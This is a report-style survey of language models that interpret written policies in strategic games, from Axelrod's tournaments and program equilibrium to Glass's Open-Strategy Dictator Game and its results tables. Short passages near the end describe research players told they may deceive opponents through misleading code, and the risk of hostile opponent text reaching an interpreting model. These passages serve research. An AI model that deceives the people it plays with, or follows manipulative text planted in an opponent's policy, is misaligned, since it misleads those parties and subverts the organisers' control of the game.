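# Language models as interpreters of natural-language policies in strategic games

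## Background: games in which strategies are submitted and read

In some strategic games, players write policies instead of choosing moves directly. A policy is a rule, fixed before play, for what the player will do in each situation, and someone or something else carries it out. Policies can be written in ordinary language because a language model can read them and make the moves. A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation or an answer. In these games, the prompt usually contains the rules and the players' policies. A model that carries out the policies is called the interpreter, and the text that one participant submits is called an entry.

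Games in which strategies are submitted and read are older than language models. Researchers first asked people to submit computer programs instead of moves, and later let those programs read each other's code.

### Basic terms

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players choose among options and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A player's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

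| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Cooperation is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that another option does better whatever the other player does. An option is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, which earns each player 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

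In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how to divide it with a second player, the recipient, who has no move. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it.

### Submitting strategies instead of moves

When the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held to find out how to play such a repeated prisoner's dilemma well. The entrants, mostly experts in game theory, submitted 14 decision rules as programs. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time, and the average payoff over all matches decided the ranking. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats the opponent's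 previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries, in which the players did not know how long a match would last.

Axelrod credited the success of Tit for Tat to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. When they added strategies from the later literature, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to Tit for Tat. An entry's rank in any tournament, including those discussed below, depends on which other strategies were entered.

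Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments submitted programs that chose their moves for them, but the programs had little information about their opponents. At each turn, a program in the second tournament received six numbers: the opponent's last move, its own last move, the two running scores, the turn number and a random number. It could infer its opponent's strategy only by playing. A game played once has no earlier moves, so a strategy like Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, cannot respond to the opponent.

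### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. Two players each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses a move. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

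His central example is very short:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine
    then cooperate
    else defect
```

The first line compares the text of the two programs character by character, without trying to work out what the other program would do. The second line applies only if the texts are identical, and the third applies in every other case, even when the opponent would have cooperated. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, gave this program its usual name, CliqueBot, and traced it to two independent inventors, Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

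If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then earns at most 1, and cannot get the 5 that comes from defecting against a cooperator. Neither player gains by switching, so two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium, and they cooperate even though the game is played only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

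CliqueBot makes precise the offer "I will cooperate if you will". This is conditional cooperation, meaning cooperation only with those whose policy meets some test. CliqueBot's test requires the two programs' texts to be identical, so it can reject a program that follows the same rule. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave two examples in an interview that Filan published as *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One author might leave an extra space in the file. Another might write "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate", which expresses the same rule in the opposite order. Either change makes the texts unequal, and two players with the same intention get 1 each. The two versions would make identical moves against any third program and differ only in the text each one checks for. LaVictoire and colleagues compared a population of such programs to a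 war between incompatible cliques. An author can add a list of acceptable variants, but then has to foresee every variant that a well-meaning stranger might write.

Later work tried to make programs respond to an opponent's behaviour instead of the exact text of its code, either by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate or by running the code to see what it does.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, named after similar results for repeated games. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces it and it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others were trying to minimize that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this guaranteed payoff is 1, since a player facing certain defection can always defect too. The proof extends CliqueBot. Everyone submits the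 same text, which specifies each player's part and how the others will punish each player who submits anything else. Comparing the texts exposes a deviation before anyone has moved, so punishment doesn't have to wait for a later round as it does in a repeated game.

The theorem permits some lopsided outcomes. Oesterheld described one in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs in the table, the first player earns 1.8 on average and the second 3.8. The first player still has no reason to switch programs, because the second would respond to any other program by defecting, which would leave the first with at most 1. The arrangement fails only if the second player cooperates less than a third of the time, because the first player's average then drops below 1. The theorem therefore shows that many outcomes, fair and unfair, can be stable,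 but it does not predict which of them players will reach.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, ran an open tournament to test the idea. Each participant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, which received the opponent's source code as input and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Every program played every other program once. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff it would have had for cooperating, while its opponent scored as if it had defected, so that nobody would gain by failing to answer. The prize was half a bitcoin.

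*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, the winner with a bias towards defection. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites this result as evidence that attempts to analyse the opponent's code had failed thoroughly. It describes the top three accurately, but the ranking was partly luck. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, a difference due entirely to their opponents' random choices, and the winner finished only five points ahead of fourth place.

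One forum member then ran the tournament another hundred times and averaged the scores. Quinn came first with 37.08 and selbram second with 36.15. Sy fell to third with 34.95, and the other two random programs dropped to sixth and seventh. Both new leaders used their opponents' code, so reading it was modestly useful, but it produced little of the mutual cooperation that the theory allows. In the official run, selbram's program defected in every match. Quinn's cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that an opponent that tried running it twice would exceed the time limit.

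The participants' explanations were mostly practical. Many programs tested their opponent by running it, but a program that chooses at random may cooperate in the test run and defect in the real one. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code. Another entrant had tried several complex strategies in Python, could not rewrite them in Scheme in time, and submitted a program that always cooperated. In the discussion of a possible second tournament, someone who had a strategy in mind but could not program it suggested that more people would play if they could submit pseudocode, an informal description of what a program should do. In 2013 a person would have had to translate each description into code.

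### From code to prose

Language models can now do that translation, or make it unnecessary. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions in passing that program games could represent interactions between language models, in which the programs are prompts that people write and the models interpret. The paper does not develop this idea, and its theorems concern ordinary programs that run one another.

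Glass argues for dropping code altogether. Comparing programs' texts fails as soon as someone rewrites a program, he says, and proofs about an opponent have worked only for programs in a specially built logical language. Such proofs are hopeless in practice for arbitrary code by an author who may be hostile. A sensible entrant today would therefore submit a program that sends the opponent's source code to an AI system, gets back a summary of the opponent's strategy, and acts on the summary. Glass argues that the program is then "vestigial" and the players might as well submit descriptions of their strategies. In his Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the entries are therefore short prose documents, and a language model decides what each dictator does. He adds that outsiders know the strategy of a company or a government through descriptions based on observation and investigation, not by reading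 its source code. Prose also opens the game to people who cannot program.

The argument is persuasive about how a player would read an opponent, but less so about what the opponent then does. In Glass's imagined contest between programs, the summary of a program may be mistaken, but the code still determines the opponent's move, and anyone can run it to check. Without code, the interpreter's reading also determines the move, so there is nothing independent to check that reading against.

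On this view, code keeps one important advantage, which is that a computer executes it the same way every time, given the same inputs. When Knight and colleagues reproduced Axelrod's second tournament more than four decades later, they could call the original functions without reinterpreting them, and most entries that changed rank moved by only one to three places. The advantage has limits. The program that finished second in the original tournament came twelfth in the reproduction, and its code contained a counter with no starting value, so numbers left over from one match could affect the next. Knight and colleagues could not tell whether the fault had influenced the original result, but they could find the faulty variable and correct it.

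Glass acknowledges that writing policies in prose has a drawback. An interpreter can recognise that two differently worded policies mean the same thing, which CliqueBot cannot, but it will sometimes misread a policy. A prose entry is only as dependable as the interpreter is likely to read it the same way twice.

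## Ways a language model can turn a written policy into moves

In exact terms, the interpreter is a function. It takes the text of a policy, the text of the other player's policy if the game makes that available, and the history of play, and it returns a probability for each legal move:

```
I(own policy, other policy, history) = probability of each legal move
```

The output is a set of probabilities because a language model normally samples its answer from the likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation on one run and defection on the next. In a game played once, the history is empty, and in a game with secret policies, the other player's policy is missing. The prompt also contains the rules and the organiser's instructions, but these are the same for every entry, so they are part of the function, as are the choice of model and its settings.

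*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines games between programs in nearly the same way. Each program takes the opponent's source code as text and returns a probability for each move. The paper distinguishes a program's text from the function it computes. The step from text to function is mechanical for code but depends on the interpreter for prose, so the same sentence can be a different policy under a different model.

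### Roles that resemble the interpreter's

Much of the research on language models in games concerns models that play for themselves. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside classic coded strategies, and made almost 32,000 decisions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports similar experiments, with a prompt that states the rules, the payoffs and the number of rounds. These models had no policy to carry out, so their moves reflect their own tendencies. When a model interprets a policy, the same tendencies fill in whatever the policy leaves out, so a model given a vague policy such as "do well" plays much as it would for itself.

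A judge reads and scores play after it has finished. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to label strategies that another model had written. If a judge misreads a strategy, the error affects the researchers' conclusions but no player's payoff. A mediator, such as those in the benchmark CoopEval, makes moves for players who choose to delegate to it, but it follows its own rule rather than a text that each player wrote.

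### Reading the text at every move

The most direct method is to send the policy to the model each time a move is due, as Softmax's online league *Negotiation Games* does. In each match, two players with written policies bargain over a pool of books, hats and balls. The whole pool is worth ten points to each player, but they value individual items differently and don't know each other's values. They alternate offers for at most ten turns, and both score zero if they fail to agree. At each turn, the server sends Anthropic's model Claude the current player's policy, private values and private notes, along with the current offer and the match history. Entrants can change their strategy just by editing the policy text.

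The investment firm Paradigm used a similar game in a one-day contest on April 9, 2026. *Negotiation Challenge*, the software for testing entries, adds an entrant's text of up to 2,000 characters to the standing instructions of one of Google's Gemini models. The model then bargains with a baseline opponent in ten games of up to five rounds each. A player who reaches a deal scores the share of the maximum possible value that they obtained, and a player who doesn't scores minus 0.5. An entry is closer to advice than to a complete policy, because Gemini already has the rules and its own valuations and could bargain without the entrant's text.

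The advice still seems to have mattered. The same kind of model played for all 65 entries in Paradigm's final standings, yet their scores ranged from 52.2% to 84.2%. Some of that spread must be luck, since ten games is a small sample. Longer entries did not always do better. One of 967 characters came 13th and one of 1,999 came 53rd, though the shortest, at 663, came last.

The contest also gives a rough idea of how repeatable such scores are. Before publishing the standings, Paradigm rescored every qualifying entry with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. The top score on its separate leaderboard, which counts repeated attempts, is 93.4%, after 61 attempts. One entrant appears in both lists with a text of 1,794 characters, scoring 87.1% on the leaderboard and 75.1% in the final standings. If the text was the same, its score fell 12 percentage points. The drop probably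 has several causes, because a new seed can change both the bargaining problems and the model's answers, and the best of 25 attempts usually overstates how good an entry is.

A participant in the 2013 discussion predicted that more people would play if they didn't have to program. Paradigm's figures offer little support for this. Its negotiation game drew 198 players, compared with 195 for a contest that required Python and 184 for one that required Rust. However, Paradigm's other contests all involve code, so it presumably attracts programmers in the first place. The negotiation players did make many more runs (3,614, compared with 2,093 in the Python contest and 2,352 in the Rust contest), perhaps because prose made it easier to try again.

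The MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) also had agents negotiate with one another, but on a much larger scale. In Softmax's and Paradigm's games, opponents see each other's offers and messages but not the policies behind them.

### Translating the text into code once

The model can instead read the policy once, before play, and turn it into a program. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used this design for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, to write strategies in plain language with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The request had three versions. One described the game, one had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and one began with a situation such as a trade negotiation and avoided the language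 of game theory. Each combination of model, attitude and request produced 25 strategies, 450 in all. ChatGPT-4o then rewrote every strategy as a Python function that takes the history of a match and returns cooperate or defect.

The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. Cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly the same. Most were variants of Tit for Tat, and with the simple request they cooperated with each other in almost every round. Aggressive strategies usually opened with a defection. Those from ChatGPT-4o scored 1.81 per round against one another, while a cooperative strategy scored 1.55 against them, so aggressive strategies did better in a mostly aggressive population.

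To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players. At each step, every player played every other. The simulation then replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of another, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and it stopped when all 12 had the same attitude. An attitude with no advantage would take over about as often as its starting share of the population, or in one run in three when the three attitudes started out equally common. From that even start, aggression took over in 14% of runs with the strategies ChatGPT-4o wrote in response to the simple request, and in 4% with Claude's. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, the figures rose to 66% and 36%. Random errors that reversed 10% of moves usually helped aggression. With Claude's self-revised strategies, they raised the share of runs that aggression won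 from an even start from 16% to 37%.

These results are better evidence of how the two models devise strategies than of how accurately they translate them into code. Willis and colleagues checked that aggressive strategies defected more on average, but not that each program followed its description. When a program had a bug, they repaired it by hand if the intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another. A person was therefore interpreting some of the policies too, and the worst translations never reached the tournament. ChatGPT-4o also wrote the code for Claude's strategies, so any misreading by ChatGPT-4o could have raised or lowered Claude's results.

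Translating strategies into code added exact bookkeeping. Earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time could miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Many of the translated strategies contained code that easily detected short patterns.

The drawback is that nobody exercises judgement during the match. Claude's cooperative strategies from the simple request earned 2.99 per round against each other without errors, but only 2.07 with errors. A program written to punish defections will also punish accidental ones, unless the written strategy makes an exception for them. Claude's strategies from the real-world scenarios fell only from 2.64 to 2.51, so the weakness lay largely in which situations the written strategies covered.

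The group's later work changed the translation step by having each model code the strategies it wrote. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to produce 9,216 strategies for three group games, in which players contribute to a shared good, avert a common disaster or harvest a shared resource. The instructions called for either a selfish or a collective attitude, with four synonyms for each. If a program crashed, the model translated the same text again, which was rarely necessary. Programs with faulty logic were kept. This is closer to what a user would get, but the researchers still didn't measure how often the code departs from the description.

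Because the strategies were fixed programs, Willis and colleagues could test each one against all 5,461 possible records of the other players' cooperation in a four-player game of seven rounds. Having a model read the prose afresh each time would have taken about 50 million calls, even without repetitions. The tests showed that models understood the same instruction differently. In the shared-good game, Gemini's collective strategies came closest to cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's came closer to requiring only one cooperator.

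The population results were worse than in 2025. The simulations had 512 users, who copied the model and attitude of peers with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users ended up with the collective attitude, depending on the game. Total payoffs in these groups were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four.

### One policy under both designs

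Suppose an entrant in a repeated prisoner's dilemma submits the policy "cooperate unless they have been unfair lately". A translator has to decide what counts as unfair, how far back "lately" reaches and how much unfairness is too much. One reasonable result is:

```
count the other player's defections in the last three rounds
if there are two or more
    then defect
    else cooperate
```

From then on the policy is definite. An opponent who defects in every third round never has more than one defection in the last three, so the program always cooperates. The opponent averages 3.67 per round and the entrant 2. If the program used "one or more" instead of "two or more", which fits the sentence just as well, it would defect in every round after the same opponent's first defection. The entrant would then average 3.67 and the opponent 0.33.

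If two copies of the stricter program play each other and one defects by accident, the other defects in response, each then finds a recent defection in the record, and they never cooperate again. The lenient program ignores a single accident. The two programs behave identically against an opponent that always cooperates, so a quick trial against such an opponent would not show the entrant which program the translator had written.

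A model that reads the sentence at every move doesn't have to settle these questions in advance. If the history shows that the other player defected only after being defected against, the model can judge that fair. In a bargaining game, it could count an insulting offer as unfair, which a test written for defections would miss. However, it may read "lately" differently in round 20 than in round 6, or differently in a second match with the same moves. Private notes like those in Softmax's league could preserve a definition, but only if the model writes one down and keeps to it.

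Translating a policy into code fixes one interpretation, which may be wrong, and applies it consistently. If the model instead rereads the policy at every move, it always works from the author's own words but may interpret them differently each time. Under either design, an entrant can reduce the ambiguity by writing a rule that is already close to code, such as "defect if they defected at least twice in the last three rounds".

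### Reading the opponent's code and writing a reply

In another design, the model reads the opponent's submission and writes a program in response. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategic code, using SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model reads a program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check whether models relied on names such as "Tit for Tat", the researchers also removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, then scrambled all other names.

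| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling lowered the better models' scores by only a few points, so they were following the logic and not just the labels. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. The scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are a poor guide to what current ones can do. A more lasting limitation is that the question is narrow. Both translations of "unfair lately" would get the same label in SPARC, although a patient exploiter does very well against one and very badly against the other.

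Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other over ten stages. At each stage, each copy read the opponent's program from the previous stage, wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into Python. The two new programs then played ten rounds. While running, each program also received the opponent's current source code, which it could analyse with ordinary code but not by calling a language model.

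The programs examined the opponent's code most at the first stage, when there was no earlier program to study, and much less afterwards. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models evidently read the opponent's code between matches, and their programs then relied mainly on the history of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to come from ordinary reciprocity over ten rounds, which Axelrod's entrants achieved without seeing any code.

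The models' instructions also affected the results. Some models were instructed only to seek their own payoff, some to seek it cooperatively, and some were allowed to deceive. In a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the type instructed only to seek its own payoff won from every starting mix.

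Lin and colleagues call models used in this way "approximate interpreters" and credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with reaching the idea first. No procedure can work out what every possible program will do, so they use a model's estimate. They give a model the opponent's code, have it write a program in reply, run the program, and return the payoffs and any errors to the model for another attempt. They report that this method solves several standard coordination games and a task in which players gather food together. They use "interpreter" more broadly than this report does, because their model interprets the opponent's policy but a program makes the moves.

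*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary language can convey a strategy without loss. It generates new two-player betting games similar to small poker games. Language models wrote complete strategy programs for these games in a restricted language, and the researchers generated a plain-language description of each program. From the descriptions alone, independent readers predicted the move in all 755 situations sampled from 100 programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result shows that prose can be as definite as a program. However, because the descriptions came from code that already had an answer for every case, it doesn't show that people who start from prose will write policies that definite.

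They also measured how much knowing an opponent's strategy helps. On 20 of the games, three models played the same deals with and without seeing the opponent's program. Seeing it improved their margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). For comparison, about 3.3 chips separated the strongest and weakest of the 12 models in the main tournament. On five games small enough to solve exactly, disclosure moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from roughly three-quarters of the way between the worst and best possible responses to essentially the best. The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B stayed about halfway. The models received both the program and a prose description of it, so the experiment cannot show how much the description contributed.

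In these betting games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so disclosure hurt the player whose strategy was revealed as much as it helped the opponent. The disclosed programs also could not respond to being read. Openness helped in Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma because both players could gain from cooperating and both programs could make their cooperation depend on what they read.

### Inspection, repetition and hostile text

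| Design | What people can inspect before play | What stays the same in a second run | Whose text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at every move | The policy, but not the moves it will produce | The policy only | The author's, any messages from the opponent and, in an open game, the opponent's policy |
| Translating once | The policy and the program | The program, although it draws any random choices afresh | The author's only |
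| Replying to code | Each program, once the model has written it | Each finished program, but not the series of replies | The opponent's program, including its names and comments |

Translating the policy into code does best on all three counts, but it makes inspection easier only for people who can program. Writing policies in prose was supposed to let people who cannot program take part. A description generated from the finished code, like those in GENSTRAT, would let them see how the translator had interpreted the policy and object before play began.

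Having a model write the policy as code is also only partly safer. An opponent cannot address the model through a running program that receives only a list of moves. But running code written by a model carries its own risks, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues checked theirs by hand. Models that read an opponent's code and respond to it are more exposed to manipulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told their deceptive players that opponents would read their programs and that they could mislead through the code's logic or presentation. Those players did produce feints, but gained little from them.

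Translating policies into programs has a more basic limitation when the policies are open and written in prose. A program can count defections, but it cannot determine whether an unfamiliar opponent's policy amounts to a promise to cooperate. That requires interpreting the opponent's text after the two policies are paired. The organiser could have a model translate each pair of policies afresh, but the model would still have to read the opponent's text to do so.

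## The Open-Strategy Dictator Game: design and results

In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the model reads both players' policies together, once for each decision. The players have no history and exchange no messages, so a policy can respond only to what the other player has written. The recipient influences the dictator only through the policy it would follow if the roles were reversed. Glass designed the game with unequal encounters in mind. His example is a first meeting between two civilisations in space, in which the more advanced one can study the other's norms and then decide alone whether to share or exploit.

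### The first version, November 2025

Glass first ran the game with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the interpreter. The dictator had 60 units to divide, and the model could return any two whole numbers that added up to 60. The published records have one page per round and go up to *Round 36*, which fits six entries each playing dictator once with every entry, including itself.

Two of the six policies did not depend on the recipient. "Tiger" consisted of the word "RAWR!" and an instruction to keep all 60 units, and "friend-to-all" always split them equally. The other four, conditional-cooperator, anti-exploiter, intelligence and hard-line, each included a test that the recipient's policy had to pass. All six were used again in 2026 with lightly edited texts. Tiger was renamed Selfish, friend-to-all was renamed Generous, and hard-line was renamed Cooperation coalition.

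The interpreter applied the tests loosely. The intelligence policy shares with any policy whose decisions would be hard to reproduce in a simple program, which does not test willingness to reciprocate. Even so, the interpreter classed intelligence as a conditional cooperator in *Round 30*, and in *Round 13* judged it cooperative enough for anti-exploiter to split equally with it. Conditional-cooperator also split equally with hard-line in *Round 1*, and anti-exploiter split equally with conditional-cooperator in *Round 29*. By contrast, conditional-cooperator gave tiger nothing in *Round 25*, though friend-to-all gave it 30 units in *Round 14*.

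The conditional policies differed in how they treated friend-to-all. Conditional-cooperator (*Round 18*), hard-line (*Round 6*) and intelligence (*Round 31*) each took everything from it, while anti-exploiter (*Round 33*) gave it half. How to treat a player who gives to everyone was also the main source of conflict in the 2026 tournament.

All of these rounds ended in a split of 30–30 or 60–0, although the model was free to choose anything in between. In the next version, those two splits were the only options.

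### The 2026 tournament

Glass's August 2026 paper reports a tournament of nine policies with Claude Opus 4.6 as the interpreter. The dictator either shares the endowment equally or takes all of it. Each policy acts as dictator once towards every policy, including itself, which makes 81 decisions.

The prompt first describes the model as an expert in applying decision procedures and explains the two options. It then instructs the model to follow only the dictator's policy, adding that the recipient's text is included because the dictator's procedure may depend on it. The dictator's policy follows as ordinary text, and the recipient's as a numbered list of quoted lines. The model reasons in writing, then gives a one-word decision in a fixed format. If the format is wrong, the system repeats the query, with a limit of three attempts, and no decision used up all three.

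The prompt doesn't include the size of the endowment or how the tournament scores it, so the interpreter determines only what each text implies. Glass calculates the payoffs afterwards.

The nine documents come to about 500 words in total.

| Policy | When it shares |
|---|---|
| **Generous** | Always |
| **Selfish** | Never |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's decisions depend on the other player in a way that would be hard to program without AI |
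| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient means to share with more than copies of itself and could be called kind, cooperative or generous |
| **Universalizability** | If a population made up only of copies of the recipient would mostly share |
| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient shares with conditional cooperators but not with those who wouldn't reciprocate; doubtful cases pass |
| **Mirror** | If the recipient, as dictator, would share with Mirror |
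| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient is cooperative, but not if it is also generous to selfish policies |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with a player who always shares |

Glass took the nine policies from earlier submissions and from suggestions he had requested from AI models. Selfish is the only one that does not try to cooperate, and it does not hide this. No policy pretends to cooperate in order to exploit others, and the rules ban secret signals that would let allied entries recognise each other. The organiser also screens out obvious attempts to manipulate the interpreter. The tournament therefore tests how policies written in good faith treat one another, and provides little evidence about how they would fare against a cleverly deceptive policy.

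### Payoffs

A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), where ln is the natural logarithm. This function rises more and more slowly, so the first 30 units are worth much more than the next 30:

```
payoff from 30 units         = ln(31)        = 3.434
payoff from 60 units         = ln(61)        = 4.111
cost of sharing              = 4.111 - 3.434 = 0.677
gain from receiving a share  = ln(31)        = 3.434
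gain divided by cost         = 5.07
```

A dictator who shares gives up 0.677, and the recipient gains 3.434. Glass calls the ratio of these amounts, 5.07, the exchange rate. At this rate, a policy that shares with five more recipients still comes out ahead if doing so leads one more dictator to share with it.

Any two policies meet twice, with the roles reversed the second time. Adding up both rounds gives the following payoffs for the row player:

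| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Take** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

Together, the two dictator rounds thus form a prisoner's dilemma in which sharing is cooperation, taking is defection, and each side has read the other's policy.

A policy's total follows from two counts. As dictator in nine rounds, it would earn 9 × 4.111 by always taking, and each time it shares it loses 0.677. As recipient, it earns 3.434 for each share it receives and nothing otherwise. So:

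```
total = 9 × 4.111 - 0.677 × (shares given) + 3.434 × (shares received)
```

Under this formula, being easy to recognise as a cooperator matters about five times as much to an entrant as being careful about whom to share with. An entrant loses 3.434 if the interpreter misreads their policy as uncooperative when another player is dictator, but only 0.677 if it misapplies the entrant's own test and shares with someone it should have taken from.

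### The decisions and the scores

In the matrix below, S means the policy on the left shares with the policy at the top, and T means it takes. The columns are in the same order as the rows.

| Dictator | Mir. | Coal. | Chiv. | Cond. | Anti. | Univ. | Int. | Gen. | Self. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T |
| **Cooperation coalition** | S | S | T | S | T | T | T | T | T |
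| **Chivalry** | S | T | S | T | S | S | T | S | T |
| **Conditional cooperator** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T |
| **Anti-exploiter** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T |
| **Universalizability** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T |
| **Intelligence** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | T | T |
| **Generous** | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| **Selfish** | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |

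Two other models later repeated the exercise, and each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions. When policies are circular, as when Mirror faces itself, sharing and taking are both consistent answers, and the interpreter chose sharing.

Mirror shares with eight policies and receives eight shares. Cooperation coalition shares with only three (Mirror, itself and Conditional cooperator) and receives seven. Their totals are:

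```
Mirror:                 36.998 - 8 × 0.677 + 8 × 3.434 = 59.055
Cooperation coalition:  36.998 - 3 × 0.677 + 7 × 3.434 = 59.005
```

(These use unrounded values for the cost and the gain.) The same calculation reproduces all nine published totals.

| Policy | Shares given | Shares received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
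| Conditional cooperator | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
| Generous | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

Mirror won by 0.05. Compared with Mirror, the coalition gave five fewer shares, which raised its payoff by 5 × 0.677 = 3.384, and received one fewer, which lowered it by 3.434. In explaining this gap, a caption in the paper gives the number of policies the coalition exploits as five, but the matrix shows only four that share with the coalition while it takes from them: Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence and Generous. The fifth share it kept would have gone to Chivalry, which took from it in return. The paper gives the correct figure of four elsewhere.

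Such a small margin is weak evidence of which policy is better. Adding a second entry that always shared would have put the coalition ahead by 0.63, because the coalition would have taken from it and Mirror would not have. The coalition would also have come first with 56 units to divide instead of 60, because the exchange rate would have been just under five.

A single classification can greatly affect the results. In *Round 8* and *Round 22* in 2025, hard-line split equally with anti-exploiter and intelligence. In 2026 its successor, Cooperation coalition, took from both. The cause is uncertain because the interpreter, the options and some of the wording had all changed. If Cooperation coalition had split equally with both and every other decision had stayed the same, its total would have dropped to 57.651, and anti-exploiter would have risen from joint fifth to a tie with Mirror for first.

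### Which policies are dominated

Comparing payoffs against each of the nine policies shows which ones weakly dominate others:

- Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Selfish, Conditional cooperator and Intelligence. Conditional cooperator also weakly dominates Intelligence.
- Mirror and Chivalry each weakly dominate Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Anti-exploiter and Universalizability also weakly dominate Generous.

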